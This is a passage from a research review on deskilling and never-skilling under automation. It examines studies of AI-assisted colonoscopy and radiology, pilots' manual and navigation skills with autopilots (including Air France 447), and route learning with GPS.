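| Doctors | Unaided before | Unaided after | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Range of change, in points |
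|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced | 28.4% | 22.4% | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | −11 to −2 |
| Norwegian, experienced | 28.3% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) | −5 to +2 |
| Norwegian, inexperienced | 31.9% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) | −5 to +7 |

The results for both the inexperienced and the experienced Norwegian doctors are compatible with a fall of about five points. All three intervals include an odds ratio of 0.85, which would mean a fall of roughly three points. Comparing the two experienced groups directly gives a *p*-value of about 0.07, so the difference between them could plausibly be due to chance.

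The measures may also explain part of the gap. The Polish figure includes adenomas smaller than 5 mm, but the Norwegian one excludes all polyps of that size. Since the Polish doctors went on finding advanced adenomas at the same rate, the decline may have been largely in the small growths that the Norwegian measure leaves out, in which case both studies could be right. Recalculating the Polish result for adenomas of 5 mm or more could test this.

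### Does the loss appear only during alternating use?

Pedersen and colleagues suggest the other explanation, that the effect may be stronger when doctors alternate between working with and without the AI, as in Poland, than when it is removed entirely, as in Norway. A doctor who has the software on Monday may search on Tuesday as if it were still there. Yuichi Mori is an author of both studies.

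The Norwegian data fit this explanation but do not test it. The last phase lasted months, so a dip in the first week or two after removal would have had little effect on the average. Comparing each doctor's first 20 unaided colonoscopies with later ones would be more informative, though with so few doctors only a large dip would be detectable.

A Japanese study is a better test because its doctors also alternated between working with and without the AI. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one centre for three years after it had installed CADe in half of its endoscopy rooms. They matched 2,356 patients examined with the software to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. They tracked the results with a cumulative sum, a running total that moves up or down after each case depending on whether the doctor found an adenoma.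 A lasting change in skill changes the slope of this total.

Unaided detection did not decline. Doctors whose adenoma detection rate had been 25% or higher before the software arrived improved in their unaided work, and those who had started lower showed no significant change. The gap between the two groups widened, whereas regression to the mean would have narrowed it, so the better doctors' improvement is harder to dismiss as a statistical artefact.

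If alternating use were enough to cause a loss, these doctors should have shown one. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software. Pedersen and colleagues point out that three years of ordinary learning could have affected the results, and this learning may have hidden a loss.

*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the Japanese study, calls the results reassuring but notes that the study covered a single centre, included no beginners and had developers of the software among its authors. The editorial also says that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced endoscopists. This is wrong, or at least misleading, because all of the Polish doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

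The two studies of alternating use therefore had conflicting results, and neither compared its doctors with doctors who had no access to the software. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent. Okumura's group says recent studies, including one by Takasu, Kogure and colleagues (2025), differ too much in periods, populations and methods to settle the matter.

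According to Tucker, the Polish researchers said that stronger claims would need randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works under different conditions in random order. Such a trial could test the alternating-use explanation by having doctors spend some months using the software on half of their days and other months without it. If the explanation is right, they should find fewer adenomas on their unaided days during the months of alternating use than during the months without the software.

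### Whether doctors miss the growths that matter

Most of the evidence concerns adenomas of any size, and many small ones never become dangerous. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, looked at the more serious growths in the Japanese data and concluded that doctors had found more large adenomas, more high-grade ones and more invasive cancers when the software was off. They suggest that the software may distract doctors by drawing attention to trivial growths.

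This claim is about harm while the aid is on, so it is separate from deskilling, but it affects how to read a withdrawal test. If Henry and East are right, a hospital that judged its doctors only by their adenoma detection rate could record a decline when it switched the software off, even as the doctors found more cancers.

In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's group gives figures of 4.6% for high-grade adenomas and 1.8% for invasive cancers in the group without the software, against 3.0% and 0.7% in the group with it. They argue that the numbers are small and that the cancers averaged about 20 mm across, too large for a doctor to need help seeing them. The groups probably differed in some way that the matching did not capture.

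The counts in the same reply weaken part of the case for distraction. Doctors found 79 high-grade adenomas without the software and 72 with it, in groups of 2,356 patients each. Those rates are nearly the same, at 3.4 and 3.1 per 100 patients. The larger gap in the quoted percentages would make sense if they were shares of all growths found, because the software helps doctors find many more small growths, which lowers the share that are serious.

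The gap in cancers, 31 against 16, is harder to explain away, because chance alone would produce a difference that large only about three or four times in 100. The size of the cancers is a good reason to suspect that the patients differed, but it does not prove that they did. Either way, doctors who had been using the software for up to three years showed no sign of overlooking cancers without it.

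It is also uncertain how much finding additional small adenomas benefits patients. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes that no randomised trial has yet shown that CADe reduces bowel cancer cases or deaths. If finding more small adenomas prevents few cancers, losing the ability to find them would matter less. Sessile serrated lesions may deserve more attention in future tests. These flat polyps are hard to see, and the Polish ADR did not include them. In their reply to the letters, the Polish researchers say that any deskilling could be greater for these lesions because finding them takes more mental effort.

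### Trainees who learned with the software

If never-skilling is a real danger in colonoscopy, doctors who trained with CADe should show it when they work without it. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*. They compared the first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies that each of six endoscopists did after qualifying. Three had trained with the software and three without it, and all six had to do at least 500 supervised colonoscopies to qualify.

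The doctors who had trained with the software had an adenoma detection rate (ADR) of 35.5%, against 30.3% for the others. The software-trained doctors also found sessile lesions in 12.5% of patients, against 7.1% for the others. Both groups exceeded the 25% minimum ADR in international guidelines.

Orzeszko and colleagues think the software's frequent alerts, including the false ones, taught trainees to inspect the bowel thoroughly. Trainees have to look closely at each marked spot to decide whether it is a polyp, so they get practice at telling polyps from false alarms. Doctors trained with the software took longer over their examinations, with a median of nine minutes compared with eight for those trained without it, but 38% of the examination times were missing.

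The inexperienced doctors in Norway showed no such lasting benefit. They had less time to learn from the software, averaging 93 colonoscopies with it, and had all learned the basics before they started using it. Perhaps doctors learn more from the software when they use it from the beginning and for longer.

It is also quite possible that the three doctors who trained with the software were simply better endoscopists. The trainees were not randomly assigned to use it, they had different mentors, and there is no record of how well they did during training. Orzeszko and colleagues cite an earlier study in which trainees' ADRs ranged from 14% to 36%, so two groups of three could easily differ by five points for reasons unrelated to the software.

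The result is less certain than the 6,000 colonoscopies make it look. The published interval for the difference in ADR, 2.9 to 7.6 points, is calculated as if the colonoscopies were independent. If *ρ*, the similarity between one doctor's cases, is only 0.01, a fifth of the value assumed in the earlier example, the interval widens to about −3 to +13 points. This wider interval includes both no effect and a small harm.

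The six doctors may also have kept using the software at times. The researchers excluded colonoscopies done with CADe after training, which suggests that at least some of the doctors still had access to it. If those who trained with CADe also used it more afterward than the others, their unaided results would reflect switching between working with and without it, as well as their training.

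## Do radiologists read worse without AI after using it?

One study of chest CT scans has tested this directly. Three radiologists reported lung nodules on fewer scans just after they stopped using AI than before they had ever used it. Three months later, they reported nodules on more scans than before they used AI. Nobody checked which nodules were real, so the study can't show whether the radiologists became less accurate. Most other research in radiology has measured the mistakes people make while AI is on, or while they expect its help.

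Direct evidence on deskilling in medical imaging is scarce. The October 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one direct study of retained skill, the Polish one on colonoscopy, but the review was not meant to be exhaustive and leaves out both the CT study and the Japanese colonoscopy study. Elnaeem (2026), in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, found no direct evidence on deskilling among sonographers, who carry out ultrasound scans. *Radiology Staff Experiences With Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Radiology Practice*, a study of a Swedish hospital, treats deskilling in radiology as an open question.

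### A dip and a recovery on chest CT

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance*, took 980 chest CT scans that three senior radiologists had reported before they began using AI for such scans. The radiologists then worked for about 26 months with software that detects lung nodules, small spots that are usually harmless but occasionally an early cancer. After they stopped using it, each radiologist reread their own old scans without AI, and did so again after three months without it.

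| Reading | Conditions | Scans with a reported nodule |
|---|---|---|
| First | Routine reports, before using AI | 370 of 980 (37.8%) |
| Second | Reread from the images alone, after about 26 months with AI | 260 of 980 (26.5%) |
| Third | Reread in the same way, after three months without AI | 423 of 980 (43.2%) |

The same radiologists read the same scans each time, so a change in patients cannot explain the results, as it might in the Polish study. Chance variation between scans is also unlikely to explain them, since the odds ratio for the second reading against the first was 0.60 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.67). But three radiologists are too few to show how others would respond.

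The drop between the first two readings may have had little to do with AI. The radiologists did the first reading to write reports that would guide patients' care, but in the second they were rereading old images for a study and may not have bothered to record a tiny spot. Nodules of 5 mm or less accounted for most of the drop. However, the third reading took place under the same conditions as the second and produced the highest figure, so those conditions alone cannot explain the drop.

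The rise has other possible explanations. By the third reading, the radiologists had already seen every scan twice, and they may have guessed that the study was about missed nodules. A control group that reread its own old scans on the same schedule would have shown how much of the dip and recovery came from rereading.

If the recovery was real, the dip before it looks more like a change of habit than a loss of knowledge. Radiologists who had forgotten how to recognise small nodules would probably have needed more than three months of ordinary work to relearn the skill. A habit of searching less thoroughly could fade within weeks, and the Norwegian colonoscopy study could easily have missed a dip that short.

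It is also unclear which reading was most accurate, because Wu and colleagues had no reference standard, an independent record of which nodules were really there. The extra nodules in the third reading could be real ones that the radiologists had overlooked in the second, or blood vessels that they mistook for nodules. A panel of experts could settle this by marking the true nodules on all 980 scans and scoring the three readings against those marks. For now, the study gives hospitals a reason to watch how radiologists report small nodules when the AI is unavailable.

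### Missing what the software misses

Radiologists can make more mistakes while using AI without having lost any skill. In *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. Of the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers caught a median of 71% without AI and 39% with it, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*.

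The readers had found many of those cancers unaided only six weeks earlier, so they almost certainly could still find them. With the AI on, they seem to have assumed that an area without a mark had no cancer.

Hospitals need to know whether radiologists are relying on the software or have lost skill, because the remedies differ. If radiologists are relying on the software, the hospital can change when the marks appear, or switch them off, and should see an improvement quickly. If they have lost skill, switching the software off will reveal the problem but not fix it, and they will need practice without the aid. Relying on an aid for years could lead to a loss of skill, but an error made with the aid on is not evidence that it has.

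In an editorial on the study, the radiologist Paola Clauser noted that experienced readers judged the AI's false alarms well but tended to go along with it when it missed a cancer (reported in the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). A false alarm at least gives the reader a spot to examine. The test set contained far more AI errors than ordinary screening would, so the study shows that readers are vulnerable to such errors but does not measure how many cancers they miss in practice.

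Wrong advice can have an even larger effect when the software rates the whole image. *Augmentation or erosion?* also describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious mammograms looked after seeing a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly.

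These numbers measure how far radiologists follow advice, and the experiment did not include a later test without it. In another experiment in the review, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. Being misled by wrong advice from either source does not show that physicians have lost their skill.

### Radiologists who read both ways

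*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) is a much larger comparison that tested an older generation of software. It covered about 626,000 mammograms that 271 American radiologists read between 2003 and 2009, about four-fifths of them with computer-aided detection (CAD). The radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with CAD and 87.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

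Of these radiologists, 107 read mammograms both with and without CAD because only some of the sites where they worked had it. They caught 83.3% of cancers with CAD and 89.6% without it. The odds ratio for catching a cancer with CAD compared with without it was 0.53 (confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). Lehman and colleagues urge caution because this was a subgroup analysis and the radiologists may have used CAD for the more difficult mammograms.

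CAD may have drawn attention away from lesions that it left unmarked. Lehman and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Taplin and others in which radiologists were less likely to judge visible lesions without calcium deposits to be abnormal if CAD had not marked them.

If anything, the result for the 107 radiologists is evidence against deskilling. A loss of skill should show up when the software is off, but they did better without it. Their unaided sensitivity of 89.6% was also slightly above the 87.3% for all unaided readings in the study, about two-thirds of which came from radiologists who never used CAD.

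That two-point difference means little, because the two figures come from different analyses and Lehman and colleagues could not adjust for experience. The result is still mildly reassuring, because half of the 107 radiologists used CAD for at least 93% of their mammograms. But there is no baseline from before they had CAD, so they may have read better then.

Findings about CAD may not carry over to current AI, because current AI gives radiologists more reason to rely on it. Lehman and colleagues calculated that even on the most optimistic view of CAD, a radiologist would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to find one extra cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in which screening with modern AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading. Cancers that came to light between screening rounds were no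 more common with AI. A hospital could therefore have good reason to keep using the AI even if its radiologists sometimes rely on it too much.

### Searching less because help is coming

An aid can change how people search before it shows them anything. In *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?* (2019), Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues asked 52 non-radiologists to search 100 synthetic images for clusters of tiny specks, like the calcium deposits that can be a sign of breast cancer. Everyone did the task with and without CAD. In the CAD condition, they first searched unaided, then again with the software's marks on the image.

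The researchers tracked the eye movements of 48 participants. These participants looked at less of the image during their first search when they knew that CAD marks would follow. With CAD, they found more of the targets that it marked than they did without it. There was no significant difference for unmarked targets, perhaps because the second search made up for the less thorough first one. Trained radiologists reading real mammograms might behave differently.

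A radiologist who knows that the AI's marks are coming may search less carefully than one who knows that they are not. If a hospital runs an easy withdrawal test by having radiologists record an opinion before the marks appear, and treats those opinions as unaided performance, the scores could suggest a loss of skill that would disappear once the software was removed.

A test could separate the two effects by telling half the radiologists that marks will follow and the other half that they won't, then showing marks to neither group. The difference between the groups would show the effect of expecting help. If those who expected none still read worse than they did at baseline, lost skill or a lingering habit would be a more likely cause.

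### Agreeing with the AI more over time

Radiologists may also come to overrule an AI less often. Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced AI to detect pulmonary embolism, a blockage in a lung artery, usually by a blood clot. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's embolism findings at first and 12% by the second year.

The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have been checking it less. Patient mortality did not change, which is somewhat reassuring about the results of radiologists working with the AI but is little evidence of what they could do alone. The number of scans each radiologist read per month also nearly doubled, so they got more practice, but with the AI's answer in view.

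### Residents who learn with AI

In *Upskilling or deskilling?* (Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues, 2025), eight residents, doctors training to be radiologists, scored the severity of COVID-19 pneumonia on 150 chest X-rays, giving each a total from 0 to 18. They scored 50 without AI, 50 with AI scores they could see by clicking a button, and 50 with the AI scores always on screen. When the AI was optional, they consulted it in 70% of cases. Despite its title, the study did not test whether residents had gained or lost skill after using AI.

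The residents made smaller errors with AI. Their agreement with one another also rose, from 0.67 without AI to 0.81 with it always on, on a standard measure where 1 is perfect. Easier images do not explain the improvement, because five experienced radiologists had made slightly larger errors on the sets used with AI. But the residents never scored another set without AI afterwards, so the gains might have vanished once it was off.

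Savardi and colleagues use "deskilling" to mean following the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong by a little more than two points, which experts had set as the limit of acceptable error, the residents' errors grew about as fast as the AI's. When it was wrong by more than three points, the residents' errors levelled off at just under three points on average. The residents evidently stopped following its worst mistakes, but their own scores were still outside the acceptable range. The AI may have failed on images the residents would have found hard anyway, and they did not score those images without it.

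Studies that tested people after a course of training address never-skilling more directly, and they have found gains or no clear difference. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education*, a review, describes one in which medical students who trained with AI became better at spotting hip fractures, especially those who had started with low scores. In another, students who trained with AI did about as well on chest X-rays as those who trained without it. Students in the chest X-ray study practised on only 15 cases, compared with 100 in the hip fracture study, and they had a less accurate AI and a harder task.

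*Artificial intelligence in radiology education* summarises a small randomised study in which 12 radiology residents learned to classify breast ultrasound images. After training, those who studied alone scored an average of 38, those who learned with computer-aided diagnosis scored 52, and those taught in person by an expert scored 54. Residents learned much more with the software than by studying alone, at least over a short course. But a residency lasts years, and a resident who has AI every working day may get far less practice deciding alone than students in a short course designed to teach them.

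## Which flying skills fade under automation?

Airline pilots who have relied on automation for years can still steer a large jet by hand fairly well. They have more trouble with the mental work of flying, such as keeping track of where the aircraft is and working out which instrument has failed. The evidence for this contrast comes mainly from one simulator study of 16 pilots, which had no baseline. Larger studies have found that pilots with more recent practice fly more accurately by hand, but they can't show that automation caused the difference. The only experiment that randomly assigned people to an aid tested students on flight planning.

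### What the automation takes over

On a modern airliner, the autopilot moves the controls to hold a chosen course and height, and the autothrottle adjusts engine power. A flight director calculates and displays the control movements needed, so a pilot flying by hand only has to follow its cues. Without these systems, pilots need hand-eye skills to scan the instruments and move the controls in response.

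The flight management computer takes over much of the navigation. Pilots enter the route before departure as a series of points. In flight, the computer tracks the aircraft's position, directs it from each point to the next, and calculates distance, time and fuel. Another system monitors the instruments and alerts the crew when one fails.

Without automated help, pilots have to keep a mental picture of where they are, plan the next step and notice faulty readings themselves. "You have to build that picture, rely on it, and update it," Stephen Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, told Inside Science.

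Hand-eye and cognitive skills seem to fade at different rates. In a 1971 study by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, people learned to fly by instruments and then stopped flying for four months. Those who had learned the hand-eye skills well kept most of them, but their cognitive skills, such as remembering procedures, declined significantly.

Airline pilots, by contrast, keep flying, and they can sometimes switch the automation off for practice. Airlines also expect them to check the computer's work during the flight. A pilot who does both might keep both kinds of skill.

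### Sixteen pilots with less automation

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who had flown almost 18,000 hours on average. All said they had trained thoroughly in flying without an autopilot or flight director, but only two still practised it at least sometimes. In a simulator, they flew arrivals, approaches and missed approaches (breaking off a landing and climbing away). A copilot carried out routine tasks on request but gave no advice.

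The pilots mostly flew well by hand, and Casner and colleagues describe these skills as rusty but largely intact. During arrivals without the autopilot or flight director, the pilots strayed more than 300 feet from 5 of 48 assigned altitudes, compared with 1 of 48 when the autopilot was on. They missed 7 of 48 assigned speeds by more than 10 knots, compared with 4 of 48 with the autopilot. Automation made no significant difference during arrivals, though a study this small could easily miss a real effect. The pilots had the most trouble with speed during missed approaches, where they missed 14 of 64 assigned speeds while flying by hand.

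To test navigation, the researchers took away the flight management computer and had the pilots use older equipment that relies on radio beacons. All 16 had trained on it but no longer practised with it. Fifteen could tune it correctly, so they still remembered how it worked, but many lost track of the plan. Four never began a descent that they had just read aloud from the chart, four did not set the final approach course, and six flew the wrong heading after breaking off the landing. Only one pilot completed the exercise without such an error.

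The researchers then caused three instrument failures, with the automatic alerts disabled. Pilots nearly always noticed that something was wrong but often didn't find out what. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots remarked on a problem, but only 11 checked the other altimeters. Twelve strayed from their assigned altitude. Pilots who had practised such failures at their airline did no better. Casner and colleagues suggest that this training may cover only a few familiar failures.

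Without a baseline, these results do not show how much skill the pilots had lost. Holding a height and diagnosing a faulty altimeter are different tasks, and the second may be harder. Pilots fresh from training might have made many of the same mistakes. Using the same simulator to test pilots who still navigate by radio beacons would give a useful comparison. A real copilot would have pointed out some of the errors, so an airline crew would probably do better than these pilots.

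### What the pilots were thinking about

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally or something unrelated. They reported unrelated thoughts 20% of the time when the flight management computer was handling navigation and 5% of the time when it was not.

Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Mind-wandering statistically accounted for about 30% of the differences between pilots in these errors, but with only 16 pilots, the true share could be from about 1% to almost 70%. Casner and colleagues found no such link for errors in hand flying.

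They suggest that some pilots let the computer navigate without following what it is doing, and so lose the habit of keeping track themselves. If so, a pilot who actively checks the computer might keep the skill while using the aid. But the pilots reported their thoughts during the same simulator sessions in which they made the errors, so some may have been distracted that day without having lost any skill. Measuring attention on ordinary flights, months before an unaided test, would help distinguish between these explanations.

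### Pilots who have flown by hand recently

Hand flying may still suffer when pilots rarely do it. *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (Ebbatson, 2009) describes a harder test than Casner's, taken by 66 pilots from one airline. They flew a simulated Boeing 737 towards the runway on one engine in a crosswind, without the autopilot, flight director or autothrottle. Cloud then forced them to break off the landing. Examiners judged that 78% of the pilots had the desired level of skill and 22% were weaker but tolerable.

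The pilots had flown between none and ten approaches by hand in the previous month, with an average of three. Those who had flown more held their speed more steadily on the approach. The correlation between recent approaches and variation in speed was −0.44, so recent practice accounted for about a fifth of the differences between pilots in how steadily they held their speed. Recent practice was not significantly related to how closely they followed the path to the runway, and total flying hours did not predict performance.

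Ebbatson compared recent practice with about 70 measures of performance and found 12 significant links, where chance alone would produce three or four. The overall pattern is therefore probably real, but any single link is less certain.

Recent practice may maintain pilots' manual flying skills, or skilled pilots may choose to fly by hand more often, while those who doubt their handling leave the autopilot on. Ebbatson acknowledges that how much pilots have recently flown by hand may depend on their attitudes, as well as on their routes and the weather.

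Pilots' own opinions are not enough to show whether their skills have faded. When Ebbatson asked pilots whether flying highly automated aircraft had affected their manual skills, 77% said their skills had deteriorated, 16% saw no effect and 7% thought they had improved. But in a 2008 study by Gillen, pilots rated their skills more highly than their simulator results justified.

### Short-haul and long-haul pilots

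*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hörmann, 2016) compared 126 pilots whose amount of practice depended mainly on which fleet they flew with. A European airline selected the pilots at random, which avoids the risk that only confident pilots volunteer. They had to follow radio beams down to a runway by hand, without the autopilot or flight director.

| Group | Average age | Years since flight school | Landings in past 30 days |
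|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 30 | 6 | 16 |
| Long-haul first officers | 36 | 12 | 2 |
| Short-haul captains | 43 | 18 | 17 |
| Long-haul captains | 50 | 24 | 4 |

The long-haul pilots strayed further from the beams. Whether pilots flew long-haul or short-haul predicted their accuracy better than any other factor, and recent practice mattered more than total flying hours or time since flight school. Age is unlikely to explain the difference, because the long-haul first officers were younger than the short-haul captains and had finished flight school more recently.

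*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues), an earlier analysis by the same group, compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers, the two extremes. Seven of the captains and two of the first officers went outside the limits for a pilot's licence. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about seven times in 100, so the difference could be due to chance. But the captains' typical deviations were more than twice as large as the first officers', and chance is very unlikely to explain that.

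The aircraft could be part of the explanation. Short-haul pilots flew a simulated Airbus A320 and long-haul pilots a simulated A340, which is more than four times as heavy. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018) acknowledge in *Stirring the Pot* that their data cannot fully separate the effect of the aircraft from that of practice. They note that Airbus designed the two aircraft to handle alike, which makes a large aircraft effect less likely.

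Long-haul pilots may also fly in a different style. Short-haul pilots kept correcting their height in 78% of the measured flight segments, compared with 57% for long-haul pilots. Long-haul pilots more often left a small, steady deviation uncorrected, which takes less effort. Some of the difference in accuracy could therefore reflect how much deviation a pilot tolerates, although the researchers had asked everyone to fly as accurately as possible.

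Even if differences in practice explain the whole gap, automation may not be the cause. Both fleets use it heavily, and long-haul pilots make few landings partly because their flights are long, so they would make few even without an autopilot. The study is good evidence that pilots need regular practice, but its full title names flight deck automation as the cause, which the comparison does not establish.

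A 1995 study by Veillette addressed the question more directly by comparing pilots used to automated aircraft with pilots used to conventional ones. Those used to automation strayed further from the ideal path. But pilots aren't assigned to aircraft types at random, so the groups may have differed from the start.

An airline could test the effect of practice by giving a random half of its long-haul pilots regular hand-flying sessions for several months, then assessing all the pilots in the same simulator. To measure the effect of automation, it would also have to vary how much pilots use the autopilot while keeping their number of flights the same.

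### Planning flights with an app

In *Cognitive skill degradation*, Volz (2018) ran a randomized experiment on flight planning. Volz first interviewed six pilots, whose answers suggested that calculation and estimation were the planning skills most likely to fade. Estimation helps pilots check the software, because a pilot who knows roughly how much fuel a trip needs can notice an implausible figure, such as one caused by entering the wrong distance.

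In the experiment, students with no experience of flight planning learned to calculate headings, speeds, distances, times and fuel with a circular slide rule. They trained until they could answer every practice question correctly. They then came back for five sessions, two weeks apart, with six questions in each.

All the students used the slide rule in the first and last sessions. In the three sessions in between, one group kept using it, one used an app that did the same job, and one alternated between the two. Of the 59 students who started, 46 finished.

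| Tool in the middle sessions | Students | First session | Last session | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slide rule | 18 | 70% | 50% | −20 |
| Alternating | 12 | 83% | 47% | −36 |
| App | 16 | 77% | 37% | −40 |

Students who had used the app lost 20 points more than those who had kept using the slide rule, or about one extra question out of six. The difference was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.045). But the app group had started seven points higher, so it scored only 13 points lower in the last session, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The app group also found the last session harder work than the first, while the slide-rule group found it slightly easier.

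The alternating group lost almost as much as the app group, even though it had used the slide rule once in between. With only 12 students, its result did not differ significantly from either other group's, so the experiment can't show whether occasional practice protects the skill.

Much of the loss was ordinary forgetting, since even the students who used the slide rule every time got worse, mainly in the first two weeks. They had only just learned the method, and nobody told them which answers were wrong, so experienced pilots would probably remember more.

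The experiment also doesn't show that the app did any harm beyond replacing practice, because it lacked a comparison group that did no flight planning for those eight weeks. Volz concludes only that using the app was not enough to maintain the skill.

This experiment came closer than any other in aviation to testing decisions, but it tested only the arithmetic behind them. The students did not have to choose a route or judge whether the weather was safe. They also did not have to catch a mistake by the app, which the pilots in the interviews thought was an important skill. A further test could give people finished flight plans, some with planted errors, and count how many errors they question.

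### When the autopilot disconnects without warning

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed on Air France flight 447. The airspeed readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot and automatic thrust control suddenly disconnected. The captain was resting, which left two copilots to fly by hand. The one at the controls raised the nose too far, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift to hold it up. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* records that a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds and that all 228 people on board died.

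The copilots had to deal with much more than the loss of the autopilot. The aircraft had lost the automatic protections that normally prevent a pilot from stalling it. The flight director disappeared and returned several times, and may have displayed misleading cues. Late in the descent, the stall warning stopped when the measured speed became very low and started again when the pilot lowered the nose, so the right response seemed to cause the warning.

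In its final report, quoted by FlightGlobal, the French accident investigation agency BEA attributed the pilot's excessive control movements to "the startle effect and the emotional shock at the autopilot disconnection". It added that a lack of training in the delicate handling needed at high altitude made the problem worse. The copilots had practised stalls only at low altitude, in exercises where they knew the warning was coming.

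This account is closer to never-skilling than to deskilling. The investigators pointed mainly to training the copilots had never received, and did not show that the copilots had lost a skill. They also warned that training practices limited pilots' ability to acquire or maintain basic flying skills, a warning that covers both problems. Haslbeck and colleagues cite the accident as an example of poor manual flying after too little recent practice and training, but the investigators' findings support the point about training more directly than the point about recent practice.

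The pilots in Casner and colleagues' study faced a similar failure when the researchers made all the airspeed readings wrong. Fifteen of the 16 flew close to a stall. At the first stall warning, 14 lowered the nose, but only five added power. Half of the pilots solved the problem after at most two warnings, while the others had four to 13. These pilots knew they were in a simulator and had already dealt with two other instrument failures, so they were probably less startled than the Air France crew.

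One accident cannot show how often pilots would fail in this way. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings before and stayed close to their intended flight path. But BEA also found that crews in earlier incidents had not reacted to stall warnings as expected and tended to treat them as false alarms.

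## Do users of satellite navigation find their way worse without it?

The Boeing 747 pilots who had to fly without their flight management computer often lost track of the plan. Drivers and walkers use satellite navigation for much the same work. Researchers have asked whether people learn a route while a device guides them along it, and whether years of guidance weaken their ability to find their way in a new place.

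People seem to learn less about a route when a device guides them, although experimental results are mixed. The evidence that years of use reduce general navigation ability is weaker. It comes mostly from comparing heavy and light users, who may have differed before they used a device.

GPS (the Global Positioning System) is the satellite network that devices use to work out their location. Researchers also use the name for the apps and car devices that rely on it.

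### What a guided trip teaches

*Don't ditch your paper maps just yet* (Jarrett, 2008) describes a 2008 experiment by Toru Ishikawa and colleagues in which 66 people had to walk to six places in a city. Of these, 22 used a phone with GPS, 23 used a paper map, and 21 had walked the routes beforehand with a researcher. The routes were at most 325 yards long, with three turns each. The GPS users walked further and stopped more often than either of the other groups.

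The GPS users also made larger errors in judging directions and drew less accurate sketch maps than the people who had been shown the way, but that group had already walked each route twice. The study's abstract, which Nova (2008) quotes in *GPS versus maps versus direct experience*, mentions no such difference between the GPS users and the map users, who had walked each route only once.

The GPS users had trouble even with the device on, so the device was probably part of the problem. Its screen was too small to always show both the user's position and the destination, and the researchers thought unfamiliarity with the technology also contributed. They tested what people knew about the routes, not whether they could walk them again unaided.

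Sugimoto, Kusumi and colleagues (2021) ran that more direct test in *Online mobile map effect*. Twenty young adults in Kyoto walked one route of about a kilometre with a map on a phone and another with a paper map. The phone showed their position and the route but gave no turn-by-turn instructions. After each walk, they had to find their way back to the start without a map.

With the phone, all 20 people followed the route correctly on the way out, but four strayed on the way back. With the paper map, two strayed on the way out and one on the way back. The researchers scored how closely each walk matched the correct route. Scores fell significantly on the way back after people used the phone (*p* = 0.031), but not after they used the map.

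That result depends on a few people, because most of the walks were perfect. If we count only how many people strayed on the way back, the difference between four and one could easily be due to chance. The paper map also showed the streets at four times the scale of the phone map, unless people zoomed in. Giving everyone the same phone map, but hiding the position marker from half of them, would show whether the marker caused the difference.

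Before walking back, people were equally confident whether they had used the phone or the paper map, so if they had learned less with the phone, they hadn't noticed.

Other experiments have had mixed results. The review *GPS use and navigation ability* (Miola, Muffato and colleagues, 2024) includes six experiments that compared what people knew about an area after exploring it with or without GPS. GPS users knew less in two, did better on some measure in two, and did about as well in the other two. In one of the experiments where they did better, people could keep using GPS during the test.

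One of the results unfavourable to satellite navigation comes from a 2012 study by Münzer and colleagues. People who followed GPS-style directions made fewer wrong turns than people with a map or a compass, but learned less about the layout of the area.

### Making the user do some of the work

How a device gives help may matter as much as whether people use one. In 2007, Avi Parush and colleagues had people navigate a virtual building. Some could see their position all the time, while others saw it only when they asked and had to answer occasional quizzes about where they were.

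Waters and Winter (2011) report in *A wayfinding aid to increase navigator independence* that people who had to ask and answer quizzes did better when they were later in the same building without the aid. They were also better at judging the direction of places they couldn't see.

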